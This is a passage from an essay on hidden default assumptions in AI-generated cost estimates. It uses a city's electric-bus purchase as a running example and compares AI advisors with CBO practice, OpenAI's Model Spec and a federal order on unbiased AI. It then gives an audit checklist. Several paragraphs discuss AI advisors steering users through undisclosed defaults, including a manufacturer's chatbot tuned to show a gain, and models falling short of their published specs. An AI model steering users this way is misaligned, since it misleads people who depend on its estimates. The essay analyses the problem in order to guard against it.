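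CBO used side-by-side baselines for the Senate tax bill in 2025. This works for one disputed choice but quickly becomes unmanageable as choices are added. The three two-way choices in the bus example produce eight results, and adding the medical savings and the charging times would make 32. The advisor therefore has to pick which comparisons to show. A reasonable rule is to show those that change a gain into a loss and leave out those that only change the size of the gain or loss.

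A range for the buses would run from a loss of $12 million to a gain of $23 million. This is accurate but gives the official very little information, and it doesn't show that inspecting the old buses would narrow the range by $15 million. Users may also assume the middle of the range is the most likely result, although nobody has estimated any probabilities.

Miao and colleagues propose a more informative way to show where one answer falls among the alternatives. Their "m-value" is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same question would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If all eight bus results were equally plausible and somebody reported the $22.8 million gain, its m-value would be one in eight. To estimate m-values for real research, they have AI agents try many plausible analyses and record them all. They applied this method to the study in which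 human teams analyzed immigration and support for the welfare state. About 13.5 percent of the human results fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the agents' range, compared with the 5 percent expected if the teams had picked analyses at random from that range.

The method is fairly cheap. One agent's analysis in the main experiment cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so a hundred would cost about $168. But a low m-value only means that few of the agents' analyses gave such a result. If the agents all share a habit, as Gao and Xiao's 150 agents did with trend lines, a sensible analysis that departs from it will look extreme.

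Asking the user works best for facts the user probably knows. An official may well know what the garage has quoted for repairs, but probably hasn't thought about interest rates. Some questions also push people toward an answer. "Should I include the health benefits of cleaner air?" makes leaving them out sound callous, while "Should I stick to the city's actual costs?" makes including them sound like cheating. Most people want an answer, so a list of five clarifying questions will annoy them.

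The best approach is probably to give an estimate based on a published default, name the one or two changes in assumptions that matter most, and ask a question about facts. An answer about the buses might read: "Over a fifteen-year life, at 3 percent interest, the electric buses gain about $7.8 million. If the city pays more than about 5.6 percent interest, they lose money. This assumes the old buses need no major repairs. Has anyone estimated what those repairs would cost?" This is short enough for a chat and gives the official a provisional answer and the reasons it could change.

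### What an AI advisor can borrow from CBO

Several of CBO's habits would work for an AI advisor with little change, and publishing its rules is the easiest to copy. But published rules have limits, since Representative Cline still had to ask what CBO's baseline assumed. An AI advisor should therefore publish its defaults and also state the ones that matter in the answer itself, where a user will see them.

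Equal treatment is harder for an AI system than for CBO. CBO requires its cost estimates and reports to be consistent with its budget and economic projections, so analysts in different departments share the same assumptions. An AI model may answer each question separately and choose new assumptions each time. Suppose the official asks about the buses on Monday and the advisor uses 3 percent interest over fifteen years. On Tuesday the official asks about new water pipes, which also cost $40 million but save $4.2 million a year, and the advisor uses 7 percent. The buses appear to gain $7.8 million and the pipes to lose $1.7 million, although the pipes are the better investment and would gain about $10 million at 3 percent.

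CBO also produces a second estimate when a member of Congress asks for one and it has time. An AI advisor can do this for any user in seconds, but users have to know what to ask for. Senator Merkley knew that the baseline was in dispute in 2025, but a city official may never have heard of a baseline. When an advisor detects that another common assumption would reverse its answer, it should therefore mention this without being asked.

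CBO's rules on conflicts of interest are also worth copying. The agency bars employees from having financial conflicts of interest, and it considers outside experts' financial interests and political activity when choosing advisers. An AI company has a financial interest in how its model answers a question about what a law restricting AI would cost the economy. The company can't remove that interest, but it can have the model disclose it, and it can put the same question to competitors' models to see whether the answers differ.

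An AI advisor can answer the city's question with two results when one would mislead. CBO lacks that freedom because a presiding officer needs a single number to rule on a bill.

### What only an elected body can do

When people object that CBO counts ten years instead of thirty, analysts can answer that Congress set the rule and can change it, and that voters can elect a different Congress. An AI company that picks ten years can't give a similar answer. Its customers can complain or switch to another product, but they didn't choose the people who set the default, and they may not know it exists.

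Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, argue that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible and that what matters is whether the choices are "visible, documented, and contestable." An AI company can easily make its defaults visible and documented by publishing them and stating them in answers, but making them contestable takes more work. The paper's own tool, for example, scores AI policies on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Users can inspect the scoring, but those who care most about the environment won't find a category for it.

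One partial solution is to use the rules of whoever will make the decision. If the city council has voted to judge purchases over twenty years at a 4 percent discount rate, the advisor should use those figures for a question about the city's buses. The council has the authority to make that value choice, and residents can vote its members out. By the same rule, the advisor would score a federal bill against CBO's current-law baseline unless the user asked for something else.

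This solution has limits. An official rule may exist because it suits the majority. In June 2025, an advisor that automatically adopted the Senate Budget chairman's baseline would have reported that a bill reduced deficits when it added over $3 trillion to them. Many users also aren't asking on behalf of an official body. For example, a resident who wants to know whether the buses are good for the neighborhood has no reason to accept the transport department's rules about which effects count.

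*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) advises policymakers to choose their model and data deliberately instead of accepting whatever a provider supplies, and to make a named person answerable for each decision the model contributes to. It also warns that providers can change their terms without notice. For the buses, someone in the finance department would sign off on the interest rate, whether or not an AI system suggested it. This keeps the value choice with a person the council can question, but only if the advisor has disclosed that it made that choice.

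### What AI companies' rules cover

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to take an objective point of view by default. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally give context without taking a stance. On topics with several perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. Users can override this default, and so can developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models.

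These rules mostly concern opinions. In one example, a user asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer balances more money for public services against possible harm to investment and growth, but it contains no estimate. If the user then asked how much the tax would raise, the model would have to assume how many people would avoid it and choose how many years to count, and the rule on objectivity doesn't cover either.

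Other parts of the 2025 document come closer. OpenAI prohibited its models from steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and from deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. The $15 million of repairs would change the official's understanding of the buses. But a model that never considered the repairs hasn't deliberately withheld them, and most hidden defaults are probably unintentional too.

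OpenAI also recognized that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic can itself be biased, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative." A baseline can favor the status quo too. An advisor that assumes the status quo costs nothing to maintain will make every proposed change look expensive by comparison.

Developers can override the default, which creates another problem. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction. A bus manufacturer could similarly put a chatbot on its website and tell it to count twenty years at 3 percent, which gives a gain of $19.5 million. Every figure would be correct, and the chatbot might not break OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid some kinds of intentional deception. The standard is stricter in ChatGPT itself, where OpenAI's models must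 not let outside customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It is organized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under the spec, models can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). They also shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear.

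The new rule in OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to defaults is in a section about using memories, past conversations and other context. According to Cornelißen (2026), *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. That would stop an advisor from quietly choosing fifteen years for a user it presumes is an environmentalist. The Spec's example, though, is an agent that pays bills automatically and should check with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed, so it is unclear whether the rule also covers an interest rate in an ordinary answer.

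Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Choosing a baseline is one of those cases, because several answers are defensible. The new version does include a warning against a model privately deciding what someone really wants, which is a good argument for stating assumptions instead of guessing them.

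OpenAI gives a similar reason for not letting models choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, which is that the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Choosing a default interest rate is a much narrower judgment, but it would affect every user who asked about a bus, a bridge or a flood wall. OpenAI can't avoid that judgment by leaving the rate out of its rules, because the model will still use one.

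Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. A model with good judgment might notice a missing baseline that no rule mentions, but users can't look up its assumptions in advance. *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals, and OpenAI makes a similar admission about its own models.

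Independent testing suggests these warnings are justified. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 of the developers' published statements about how their models should behave. It used each developer's own models as judges and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. A published rule about defaults would therefore mainly give an auditor something to test.

### What the federal rules on "unbiased" AI cover

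In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

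The order doesn't mention baselines, time horizons or discount rates. An advisor that told a federal agency its electric vehicles would lose $5.9 million, without mentioning that the estimate covers only ten years, would probably comply with the order, because the figure would be accurate and the developer would not have chosen ten years for ideological reasons. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty might help, but it concerns incomplete information, and the agency would still have to choose how many years to count even if it knew every fact about the vehicles.

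The exception for judgments that users can readily see is a better model for handling assumptions. Under a similar rule for methods, a company could choose any defensible default as long as users could see it and change it. The order applies only to what federal agencies buy, so it wouldn't cover the city's advisor.

Since neither OpenAI's rules nor the order sets a default for cases like the buses, a designer has to write one. Cornelißen notes that anyone may reuse the Model Spec, so a company could start from it and add a page on methods. For questions about whether something pays for itself, the page could tell the advisor to:

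- compare the proposal with what the decision-maker would otherwise do, including unavoidable repairs;
- count the expected life of the purchase;
- use the decision-maker's borrowing rate, if the user gives one;
- report effects on other people separately from the decision-maker's own costs;
- state any assumption that would turn a gain into a loss if it changed.

### A checklist for testing an answer

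An auditor can test two of the four standards of neutrality, equal rules and full disclosure, without knowing the right answer, so it makes sense to start with those. The following tests use the bus question but would work for most questions about costs.

1. Ask the question without giving a baseline, a number of years or an interest rate. Check that the answer states the ones it used.
2. Change each assumption separately and recalculate. If a reasonable change turns a gain into a loss, check that the original answer mentioned it.
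3. Ask again as a supporter of the buses, as an opponent, and with no stated view. The numbers and their order should stay the same.
4. Ask about a rival proposal, such as new diesel buses, in a separate conversation. Check that the advisor uses the same years, interest rate and list of effects.
5. Ask for a second estimate with different assumptions, and check that the advisor provides it and still reports its usual result.
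6. Compare the spreadsheet or code behind the answer, if there is one, with the written explanation, and look for choices that the explanation leaves out.
7. Check the main figures against their original sources.
8. Repeat all of this whenever the company changes the model.

Each test needs many runs, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an advisor counts ten years in 90 percent of its answers and fifteen years in the rest. An auditor who asks five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing only ten-year answers and concluding that the default is consistent. It takes 44 runs to bring that chance below 1 percent.
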